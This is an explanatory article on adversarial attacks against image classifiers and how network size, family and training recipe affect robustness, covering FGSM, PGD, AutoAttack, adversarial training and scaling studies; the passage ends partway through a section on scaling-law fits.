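# Model size, network architecture and adversarial robustness

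## Adversarial examples, network size and network families

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to answer correctly when someone slightly alters the input to cause an error. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that has been altered within a stated limit and that the network gets wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing. They got AlexNet, the leading image classifier of the time, to label a series of ordinary photographs "ostrich" after changes too small to see.

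Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and a network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose part of a network adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. An attacker who changes every pixel by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the total, raises it by εmn. With thousands of pixels, these small changes add up to a large one.

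### How much the attacker may change

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may do. The usual assumption is a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about the network, including its parameters. The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker may change the input, and it depends on how one measures the change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

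Most results in this field use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, stored on a scale from 0 to 255. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the brightness range. The customary l2 budget is 0.5, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of it to change a single number by half the range, or make much smaller changes across the whole picture. Changing all 3,072 numbers by the full 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and ε.

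These budgets are meant to be small enough that the correct label stays correct, and it usually does. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that roughly one attacked image in ten no longer fits its label, so a perfect score at 8/255 may be impossible even for humans. Norm limits are also a narrow model of real attackers, who might rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend them as a minimum test, because a network that fails it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will withstand them.

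### How the attacks work

Training a network and attacking it both use a loss function L(θ, x, y), which is high when a network with parameters θ does badly on an input x whose correct label is y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and uses the gradient to adjust x so that the loss rises. The sign of the gradient with respect to each pixel value indicates whether slightly increasing that value would raise or lower the loss.

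Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which does this in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The method is fast and crude, because the gradient at the original picture may be a poor guide to the loss a few brightness levels away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each:

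1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid brightness range (the "projection").
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

Measured robustness depends on the attack used. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack. Its clean accuracy, measured on unaltered test images, was 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

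The last two figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under *every* allowed change. One successful attack is enough to show that an image is not robust, but an image that survives an attack may still be vulnerable to a better one. Computing the exact share is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers report accuracy under the strongest attack they have tried. Other methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

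Work published between 2018 and 2020 showed how loose the upper bound can be. Some networks have gradients that are useless to an attacker, even though the networks are no harder to fool. This effect is known as gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced one case to overconfidence. The network assigned such high confidence to its predictions that the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero, so PGD had no gradient to follow. Dividing all the network's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, made the attack work again. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already found that 7 of 9 defences from a single major conference depended on some kind of gradient masking.

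Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that automatically reduce their step size when progress stalls. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. The network fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

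They ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the models' creators had reported in all but one case, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. One model fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Another fell from 31.4% to zero, although the PGD variant with the usual loss had left it at 89.48% when used alone. Mądry and colleagues' released network lost only three points, ending at 44.04%. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, largely through RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built around it. AutoAttack's figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. In comparisons of large and small networks, a weak attack may rank them by how well they hide their gradients rather than by how robust they are.

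### Three measures that can disagree

Robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget is the most common measure. Many studies instead report the average size of the smallest distortion that fools the network on each image. A larger average suggests a more robust network. Others report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that work.

Attack success rate, robust accuracy and mean adversarial distance can rank networks differently. Success rates usually count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, as in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a comparison of 18 image classifiers. If a network with 90% clean accuracy loses half of its correct answers under attack and one with 60% clean accuracy loses a quarter, both have a robust accuracy of 45%, but the success rates are 50% and 25%. Mean distance can also mislead.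 Suppose one network misclassifies half of its images once the perturbation reaches 1/255 and the other half at 20/255, while a second network misclassifies all of its images at 9/255. The first has the higher mean distance, 10.5/255, but at a budget of 8/255 it classifies only 50% of the images correctly, compared with 100% for the second.

Success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. When Su and colleagues required the wrong label to win by a wide fixed margin, attacks on one small network almost never succeeded, because its output scores covered a different range from those of the other networks. Yet the network was among the easiest to fool when robustness was measured by the smallest distortion needed. An attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed eventually, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the distortion instead.

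### Training against attacks

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on unaltered data. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack that finds, for each training image, the change δ within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is learning, which adjusts θ so that the network labels even these attacked images correctly. In practice the two alternate. PGD attacks a batch of images, the training algorithm updates the parameters on the results, and the next batch needs fresh attacks because the network has changed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with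 a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Adversarial training works poorly if its inner half, which searches for adversarial examples, uses a weak attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples at large perturbation budgets, the networks learned to handle FGSM but had no resistance to PGD. They also reported that the outer half, which trains the network on the examples, needs a network with more capacity than ordinary training does, meaning one that can represent more complicated functions.

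*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training. TRADES adds a weighted penalty to the ordinary loss on unaltered images for any difference between the network's predictions on an image and on an attacked copy. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1 to 6 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.90% to 56.43% under a long PGD attack, but lowered clean accuracy by almost four points. Robust networks have become more accurate since then, but *VanillaBench* (2026) still found a substantial gap in clean accuracy between them and ordinary networks.

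### What "larger" means

A network is a stack of layers, and its depth is the number of layers. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture, and each kernel produces a new map of responses, called a channel. The number of channels is the layer's width. A layer with 3 × 3 kernels that turns 128 channels into 128 new ones needs 3 × 3 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 weights. Because this count depends on the number of channels both going in and coming out, doubling the width throughout a network roughly quadruples the parameter count, whereas doubling the depth roughly doubles it. The parameter count is the usual, though rough, measure of capacity.

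Networks that share a basic design and come in several sizes form a family. Most families descend from AlexNet (2012), which has about 60 million parameters. It has five convolutional layers followed by a few "fully connected" layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. VGG (2014) kept this design but had more layers and used small 3 × 3 kernels throughout. VGG-16 has 16 layers and 138 million parameters, most of them in the fully connected layers.

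Residual networks (ResNets) made much greater depth practical. Each block of layers computes a correction F(x) to its input x and outputs x + F(x). The path that carries x past the block unchanged is called a skip connection, and it keeps the training signal from fading as it passes through many layers. ResNet-152 is more than nine times as deep as VGG-16 but has less than half the parameters, so a description of a network as "large" should specify whether it refers to depth or parameter count.

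WideResNets are residual networks with widened layers. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) found that a wide network with 16 layers outperformed thin ones with a thousand. In a name like WRN-34-10, 34 is the depth and 10 is the widening factor, so the main stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels where the thin original has 16, 32 and 64. Widening a network adds parameters faster than deepening it. Among the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, WRN-28-4 has 6 million parameters, while one about three times as deep (WRN-82-4) has 20 million and one three times as wide (WRN-28-12) has 53 million.

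*MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) instead introduced networks that use fewer weights, for use on phones. They replace the ordinary convolution with a depthwise separable one. A depthwise step applies one 3 × 3 kernel to each channel separately, and a pointwise step then mixes the channels at each position with 1 × 1 kernels. For the layer of 128 channels above, the depthwise step needs 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 weights and the pointwise step needs 128 × 128 = 16,384. The total is 17,536, less than an eighth of the 147,456 in the ordinary convolution. Names such as MobileNet-0.50-160 give a width multiplier (here, half the channels) and the side of the input picture in pixels, which is easily mistaken for the number of layers.

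Vision transformers, which date from 2020, use attention instead of convolution as their main operation. They cut the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Attention then combines information from all the patches in every layer, so even the first layer can relate opposite corners of the picture, whereas a convolutional layer covers only a small neighbourhood at a time.

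The practical question about all these designs is whether a larger network is reliably harder to fool, and whether it matters if the extra parameters go into width, depth or a different family. A less obvious question is whether we can tell from a network's robustness which features it relies on. Features are functions of the input that a network computes and can use to classify it, and a feature may predict the label well on clean data but stop predicting it under attack.

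## Size and network family in ordinarily trained networks

Ordinary training does not reward resistance to attack, and almost no ordinarily trained network has any at the customary budget of 8/255. Comparing networks at that budget would mostly mean comparing scores of zero. To find out whether size or design makes these networks harder to fool, researchers use much smaller budgets or measure the smallest change that fools each network. Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, usually given to networks at 224 by 224 pixels.

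### Eighteen networks in seven families

Su and colleagues made the first large comparison. They compared 18 networks that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet, with between 0.5 million and 144 million parameters. These were AlexNet, two VGGs, three ResNets, three MobileNets, five Inception networks, three DenseNets and NASNet. Inception networks run kernels of several sizes side by side. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. NASNet's design came from an automated search.

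For every network they started from the same 1,000 photographs, left out the ones it misclassified, and tried to turn each of the others into a randomly chosen wrong class. One attack was an iterated form of FGSM, close to PGD, with a binary search for the smallest ε at which it worked. The other was the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which has no fixed budget. It searches for the picture x that minimises

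$$\|x - x_0\|_2^2 + \lambda \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x) - Z_t(x),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here x₀ is the original picture, Z_i(x) is the network's output score for class i, and t is the class the attacker wants. The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive as long as some other class outscores t, and it stops falling once t leads by κ. A binary search sets the weight λ, which balances the two terms. Both attacks worked nearly every time on all 18 networks, so the networks can be compared by the size of the change. Su and colleagues also computed CLEVER, a statistical estimate of a lower bound on the change needed, for 100 of the images as a check that doesn't depend on any attack.

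Networks of the same family had similar robustness whatever their size. Among the ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks, the deeper ones withstood slightly larger changes, but only in the l-infinity norm. Across families, larger networks were not consistently more robust. AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, needed the largest changes to its input before it was fooled, and MobileNet-0.50-160, with about 1.4 million, was among the easiest to fool on every measure. But ResNet-152 has almost exactly as many parameters as AlexNet and was easier to fool, as was VGG-16, which has more than twice as many.

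Networks in the same family also tended to be fooled by the same adversarial images. Images made to fool one ResNet with untargeted iterated FGSM, which accepts any wrong label, fooled ResNets of other depths close to 100% of the time. The same was true within the DenseNets and within the VGGs. The rate was usually much lower across families, although images made against a VGG also fooled most other networks.

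Su and colleagues summed up the relation between accuracy and robustness in a fitted line:

$$\ell_\infty \text{ distortion} = [2.9 \ln(1 - \text{accuracy}) + 6.2] \times 10^{-2}$$

AlexNet's accuracy is 56.9%, so its error rate is 0.431, whose natural logarithm is −0.842. The line then gives [−2.44 + 6.2] × 10⁻², which is about 0.038 of the brightness range, or roughly 10/255. For NASNet, whose accuracy is 82.7%, the line gives about 0.011, or roughly 3/255. Halving the error rate lowers the value by 2.9 × ln 2 × 10⁻², or about 0.02. The table gives the line's values for the six networks to which Su and colleagues fitted it.

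| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | Distortion on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60 | 56.9% | 0.038 |
| VGG-19 | 144 | 71.1% | 0.026 |
| VGG-16 | 138 | 71.5% | 0.026 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.6 | 77.8% | 0.018 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 56.1 | 80.4% | 0.015 |
| NASNet | 88.9 | 82.7% | 0.011 |

### Accuracy, resolution and recipe

These six networks form the accuracy-robustness frontier, meaning that no other network in the set was both more accurate and more robust than any of them. A line fitted to a frontier has to slope downwards, because a network that is both less accurate and less robust than another is not on the frontier. Only the line's steepness and logarithmic shape are therefore findings. Networks off the frontier can lie far below it. MobileNet-0.50-160 has an accuracy of 59.1%, for which the line gives 0.036, nearly the same as for AlexNet, yet it was one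 of the most fragile networks in the set. Across the whole set, however, none of the networks more accurate than AlexNet was as robust.

Accuracy could also distort the comparison, because each network is attacked only on the pictures it classifies correctly. A more accurate network gets more of the hard pictures right, perhaps by a thin margin, and is then attacked on those too. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks on the 327 pictures that all 18 networks had classified correctly, and found the same trends.

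They could not separate design from input resolution in the same way, because the networks took pictures of different sizes. In an l-infinity attack, each extra pixel gives the attacker more to change. For the l2 results they divided the distance by the number of pixels, which overcorrects. If an attacker changes every pixel by δ, the l2 distance over n pixels is δ√n, and dividing by n leaves δ/√n. Doubling the side of the picture would therefore halve a network's score even if each pixel had to change by as much as before. Resolution cannot be the whole explanation, though, because MobileNet-0.50-160 takes unusually small pictures and was still fragile.

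Experiments that deliberately vary image resolution confirm that it affects robustness. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized the images in three small datasets and trained similar convolutional networks on each size. Robustness generally fell as the images got larger, but under most attacks it was also poor for very small images, on which the networks overfitted.

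The remaining difference is the training recipe. The 18 networks date from 2012 to 2017, and their developers used different optimisers, schedules and ways of varying the training images. Comparing the families therefore means comparing training methods as well as designs.

### Networks trained alike

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, removed most of that difference by training 49 networks from 15 families themselves. Every network made 100 passes through ImageNet, with the same random crops, flips and colour changes and the same learning-rate schedule. Only the optimiser differed. Convolutional networks used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while vision transformers, which fail to train with it, used AdamW. They then ran nine attacks at three budgets and measured the share of pictures each network originally classified correctly that survived all of the attacks.

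Larger networks were more robust in most families, including the ResNets, but not consistently in the lightweight families (MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2). In EfficientNet, whose networks grow in depth, width and input image size together, larger networks were less robust to l-infinity attacks but more robust to l1 and l2 attacks.

Tang and colleagues suspected that larger input images were the cause, since the images grow from 224 pixels on a side in the smallest EfficientNet to 240 and 260 in the next two. To test this, they used three "supernets", large networks that contain many smaller ones sharing their weights. From each supernet they drew 50 networks that differed only in input size, and in all three sets robustness fell as the input grew. The difference between the l-infinity and l2 results also fits the linear argument behind FGSM. In a weighted sum of n pixels with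 weights of similar size m, an l-infinity attack of size ε can raise the total by εmn, but an l2 attack of size ε can raise it by only εm√n, so extra pixels help the l-infinity attacker more.

Design still made a large difference to robustness among networks of similar size. WRN-101-2, a widened ResNet, and RepVGG-B3, a modernised VGG, have almost the same parameter count and clean accuracy. Under PGD at 0.5/255, 36.6% of WRN-101-2's correct answers survived, compared with 23.7% of RepVGG-B3's. Under all the attacks together, 9.6% and 4.1% survived, respectively.

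But the training recipe can matter as much as that. Changing the optimiser from SGD to AdamW raised the largest MobileNetV3's survival under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%, and its clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6%. The same change made ResNets less robust in most tests. So using the same recipe for every network doesn't make the comparison neutral, because a recipe suits some designs better than others.

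A more recent comparison within the MobileNets makes the point about size neatly. Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, attacked ready-trained networks on 1,000 pictures, one per class, that all of them classified correctly. They averaged the success rates of FGSM, PGD and C&W:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Top-5 accuracy | Attack success |
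|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V2 | 3.5 | 90.29% | 97.63% |
| MobileNet V3-small | 2.5 | 87.40% | 92.27% |
| MobileNet V3-large | 5.5 | 91.34% | 91.10% |

V3-small was harder to fool than V2, despite having over a quarter fewer parameters. V3-large has twice as many parameters as V3-small but gained only about one more point. Juraev and colleagues credit V3's new components, such as a module that turns some channels up and others down depending on the picture. They did not test these components separately, and V3's training may also have contributed.

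The other families they tested fit less well with the idea that networks in the same family are equally robust. Average attack success fell as network size increased, from 73.33% on Inception V3 to 48.57% on Inception V4 and 40.23% on Inception-ResNet-V2. These differences probably partly reflect the attacks used. The average includes single-step FGSM, and undefended ImageNet networks normally lose nearly all their accuracy to a well-run iterated attack at a budget of about 2/255. In Tang and colleagues' tests at that budget, a standard vision transformer kept 0.06% of its correct answers. A success rate of 40% therefore suggests that the attacks often failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

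### Size within a family, and a different measure of complexity

Parameter counts may simply be a poor measure of how complicated a trained network is. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tried another one, called effective dimensionality:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and z is a positive constant. Each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction of parameter space. A direction with λᵢ far above z adds almost 1 to the sum, and one with λᵢ far below z adds almost nothing. With z = 1, eigenvalues of 99, 1 and 0.01 give a sum of 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 1.5. The sum is roughly the number of parameter directions that the data determine, and it can be much smaller than the number of parameters.

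They measured this for ResNets, ShuffleNets, MobileNets, VGGs and others on ImageNet and two CIFAR datasets, then attacked the networks with PGD and AutoAttack at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. To allow for differences in clean accuracy, they divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy. Within a family, larger networks tended to keep more of their accuracy, though the gain was sometimes marginal and some families showed none. Across families, size correlated little with robustness.

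Effective dimensionality was a better guide to robustness. Networks with lower values were generally more robust, though Khachaturov and Mullins don't claim that effective dimensionality causes robustness. In most families it was lower in the larger networks, except for the ResNets on ImageNet and the VGGs on the CIFAR datasets, where it hardly changed with size or showed no clear trend. Their AutoAttack results need some caution, because they count an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's top five. AutoAttack only tries to remove the true class from first place, so the true class may well still be second and count as correct.

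Larger networks may resist common attacks only through gradient masking. Sun and colleagues tested progressively wider versions of a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, again with ordinary training. The wider versions resisted FGSM and PGD better but were more vulnerable to C&W. The gradients of the loss with respect to the picture had shrunk, which hampers FGSM and PGD but not C&W, because C&W works from the output scores instead. Sun and colleagues concluded that added capacity gives no real robustness.

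That conclusion is probably too strong. C&W doesn't limit how much it can change a picture, so the size of the change it needed would have been better evidence than its success rate. Su and colleagues measured the size of the change and found at most a slight benefit from depth. Tang and colleagues found a benefit in most families, even when a picture counted only if the network classified it correctly under every attack, including AutoAttack. These results suggest that a larger member of a family is often somewhat more robust under ordinary training, but that a single gradient attack can exaggerate the difference.

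### Corruptions are not attacks

A 2025 study seems to give size a far bigger role. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks, from ResNet-50 to models with over a billion parameters, and found that the attack success rate falls steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count:

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39 \log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

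This gives a success rate of about 42% for ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters, and about 29% for a model with ten times as many. Larger models usually train on more data, and the correlation between model size and data size in this set was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both variables together, a tenfold increase in parameters still lowered the success rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only half a point.

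The "attacks" here are of an unusual kind. The success rate is an average over six categories:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles laid over the picture
- semi-transparent grids of polygons laid over it
- objects cut out and placed on a new background
- ImageNet-C, a standard set of corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity
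- ImageNet-R, which has paintings, sketches, embroidery and other renditions of 200 of the classes

None of these searches for the change that would fool the particular network under test. The difference between the two kinds of robustness is one between an average and a worst case. For a classifier f and a fixed collection C of corruptions c, they are

$$\text{corruption: } \Pr_{(x,y),\,c \sim C}\big[f(c(x)) = y\big] \qquad \text{adversarial: } \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x+\delta) = y \text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big]$$

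A network can do well on average and have no worst-case robustness. In Zimmerli and colleagues' ranking, the best family was DINOv2, vision transformers trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures. Its largest member had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked the smallest member using PGD with a budget of 3/255 and 50 steps, and its accuracy on a set of everyday photographs fell from 94.89% to 0.00%. A strong blur, which anyone would notice, lowered the same network's accuracy by only four points.

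Belousov and colleagues even undid most of the attack by blurring the attacked pictures, which brought accuracy to 88.60%. This does not prove that blurring makes a network safe, because the attacker had not planned for the blur and could have designed the attack to account for it. It does show how closely a worst-case change is fitted to one network. Zimmerli and colleagues list the lack of gradient-based attacks as a limitation of their study and leave open whether their trends would hold under such attacks. Their formula is therefore good evidence that larger models cope better with corruptions and changes of style, but it provides hardly any evidence about adversarial robustness in the sense used elsewhere in this field.

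Even for corruptions, networks scatter widely around the line. Swinv2-L, a transformer with 198 million parameters, had a success rate of 16.8%, compared with about 30% on the line. Two copies of one network, BEiTv2-B, had success rates of 25.4% and 20.1% because one had extra training on a larger version of ImageNet.

Some changes in training move corruption robustness and adversarial robustness in opposite directions. Tang and colleagues trained the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images. Pretraining raised its score on ImageNet-C, a test of corruption robustness, from 29.9 to 50.2 but lowered its robustness to the combined attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 326 networks, found that more training data improved corruption robustness in both convolutional networks and transformers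 but reduced adversarial robustness in the transformers.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers differ from convolutional networks more than any two convolutional families do from each other, so comparing them is a good test of whether design matters. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) points out that many of the early reports that transformers were more robust compared large transformers trained on huge datasets with smaller convolutional networks.

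The controlled comparisons have produced conflicting results. When Tang and colleagues trained models under matched conditions, the transformer families ViT, ViTAE and DeiT were the most robust to attack, while convolutional networks such as ResNeXt were the most robust to corruptions. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to local windows much as a convolution uses local regions, behaved more like convolutional networks in both respects.

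*In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises a study by Bai and colleagues (2021) that found nearly the opposite. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, and trained both networks with the heavy augmentation and optimiser that transformers usually get. The two were about equally robust under PGD and AutoAttack, though the transformer still did better on ImageNet-C. Bai and colleagues also used adversarial training, so their result may not fully apply to ordinary training. But *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites Mo and colleagues (2022), who found that ordinarily trained transformers do not necessarily do better under attack either.

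Much of the disagreement probably comes from what "matched" means. Tang and colleagues gave the transformers a light recipe that suits convolutional networks, while Bai and colleagues gave the convolutional network a recipe that suits transformers. Tang and colleagues' own results show what the choice does to ViT-B/16:

| | Light recipe | Recipe tuned for transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 66.7% | 75.1% |
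| ImageNet-C score | 30.0 | 41.5 |
| Correct answers surviving all attacks at the smallest budgets | 22.3% | 18.7% |

The tuned recipe makes the transformer more accurate, more robust to corruptions and slightly easier to attack. Bai and colleagues' results differ from Tang and colleagues' in the same directions.

Changing the budget or the attack can also reverse the ranking. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the DeiT transformers did better than the ResNeXts under PGD at 0.5/255 but worse at 2/255. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports a similar reversal among networks trained on unlabelled images. Under a mild FGSM attack, one transformer had 51.42% accuracy and a ResNet trained by a different method had 42.67%. Under a stronger FGSM attack, the transformer's accuracy fell to 0.97% and the ResNet's to 15.53%.

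## What a larger network gains from adversarial training

Increasing a network's size helps more, and more consistently, under adversarial training than under ordinary training. The usual explanation is Mądry and colleagues' geometric argument about the boundary between classes.

### Why robustness may need a larger network

A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one for each label. An accurate classifier puts each picture in the right region, and a robust one must also put every allowed alteration of the picture there. With an l-infinity budget, these alterations fill a box centred on the picture, which mathematicians call a ball despite its shape.

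An example in two dimensions shows why this is harder. Two red points lie at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and a blue point lies at (5, 1). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the two colours. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 2, each point becomes a square with sides of length 4. The squares don't touch, but no straight line separates the blue square from the red ones. The blue square contains (5, 0), the midpoint of the red points, and any line with both red points on one side has their midpoint on that side too. Separating the colours now takes two lines, such as vertical ones at x = 2.5 and x = 7.5.

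The argument from this picture to network size runs as follows:

1. A robust classifier has to give a single label to the whole ball around each picture.
2. Separating the balls takes a more complicated boundary than separating their centres.
3. A small network can represent only fairly simple boundaries.
4. So a small network may be able to classify pictures accurately and still be unable to do so robustly.

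Step 1 is true by definition, and step 3 nearly so. Step 2 depends on the data and the budget. For example, if the blue point were at (5, 20), one straight line would still separate the squares. Nobody can draw the boundary between real pictures of cats and dogs, so the evidence for step 2 has to come from experiments. The conclusion is also only that a large network can represent a robust boundary, and training still has to find it.

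### Early experiments with width

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used ImageNet to test the effect of network size. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution of Inception v3 by a factor between 0.5 and 2, so the largest network had about sixteen times as many parameters as the smallest. They trained each size twice, once on unaltered pictures and once with half the pictures in each batch replaced by attacked copies.

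The training attack took a single step towards the class that the network rated least likely. Kurakin and colleagues avoided FGSM because of an effect they named label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and the step is so predictable that a network can learn to identify the label from it. One network they trained on FGSM pictures classified 88.7% of attacked pictures correctly at a budget of 8/255, but only 76.6% of unaltered ones.

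Clean accuracy rose with width in every experiment, so robustness here means accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. Without adversarial training, this ratio was highest at an intermediate width. With adversarial training, it rose steadily with width, and against one-step attacks it came close to 1 in the network with twice the usual number of filters. Making the network deeper by two blocks of layers also raised accuracy under the one-step attack at 2/255, from 73.5% to 75.4%.

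But these networks were robust only to weak attacks. Under an iterated attack at 8/255, the adversarially trained Inception v3 of normal size kept 3.0% accuracy, compared with 1.8% for the ordinarily trained one. Larger networks generally did better under iterated attacks, with some exceptions, but none came near a ratio of 1. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated attacks but gained nothing from it, and suggested that such training might need much larger networks to work.

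Mądry and colleagues did succeed in training networks on an iterated attack, using the smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers and trained each size of network on unaltered digits, on FGSM digits and on PGD digits. Both attacks had a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range.

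Under PGD training, the small networks collapsed and gave the same answer to every picture, although ordinary training could make them accurate. PGD training minimizes only the loss under attack, and a constant answer can have a lower loss there than a network that is accurate on clean pictures. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on every picture, and no attack can raise it. A network that reads clean digits well but gives the correct digit a probability of 1% under attack has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6.

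Larger networks avoided this problem, and their loss on attacked images fell as they grew. On MNIST, a network with layers of 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack, which used 100 steps and 20 random starting points. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide, and the wider network again had a lower loss under attack.

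The MNIST result matches the geometric argument's prediction, because the same small network could learn the ordinary task but not the robust one. This doesn't quite prove the argument, since the small network may be able to represent a robust boundary that training failed to find. The CIFAR-10 results cover only two widths, so they give little evidence of how long the gains continue as networks get wider.

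### What each increase is worth

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how the gain changes as networks grow. They adversarially trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. The dataset has only 50,000 training images, too few to show what a large network can do, so they used image generators to produce up to 100 million synthetic ones. In the runs used for curve fitting, each network trained on each image about once.

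They rated the synthetic images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A perfect match has an FID of 0. Their seven generator settings ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. To the results of these runs they fitted a formula that other researchers had developed for language models:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

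L is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. The terms on the right are:

- **A/N^α**, the part of the loss that comes from the network's limited size, where N is the number of parameters.
- **B/D^β**, the part that comes from limited data, where D is the number of training images.
- **E**, the part that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

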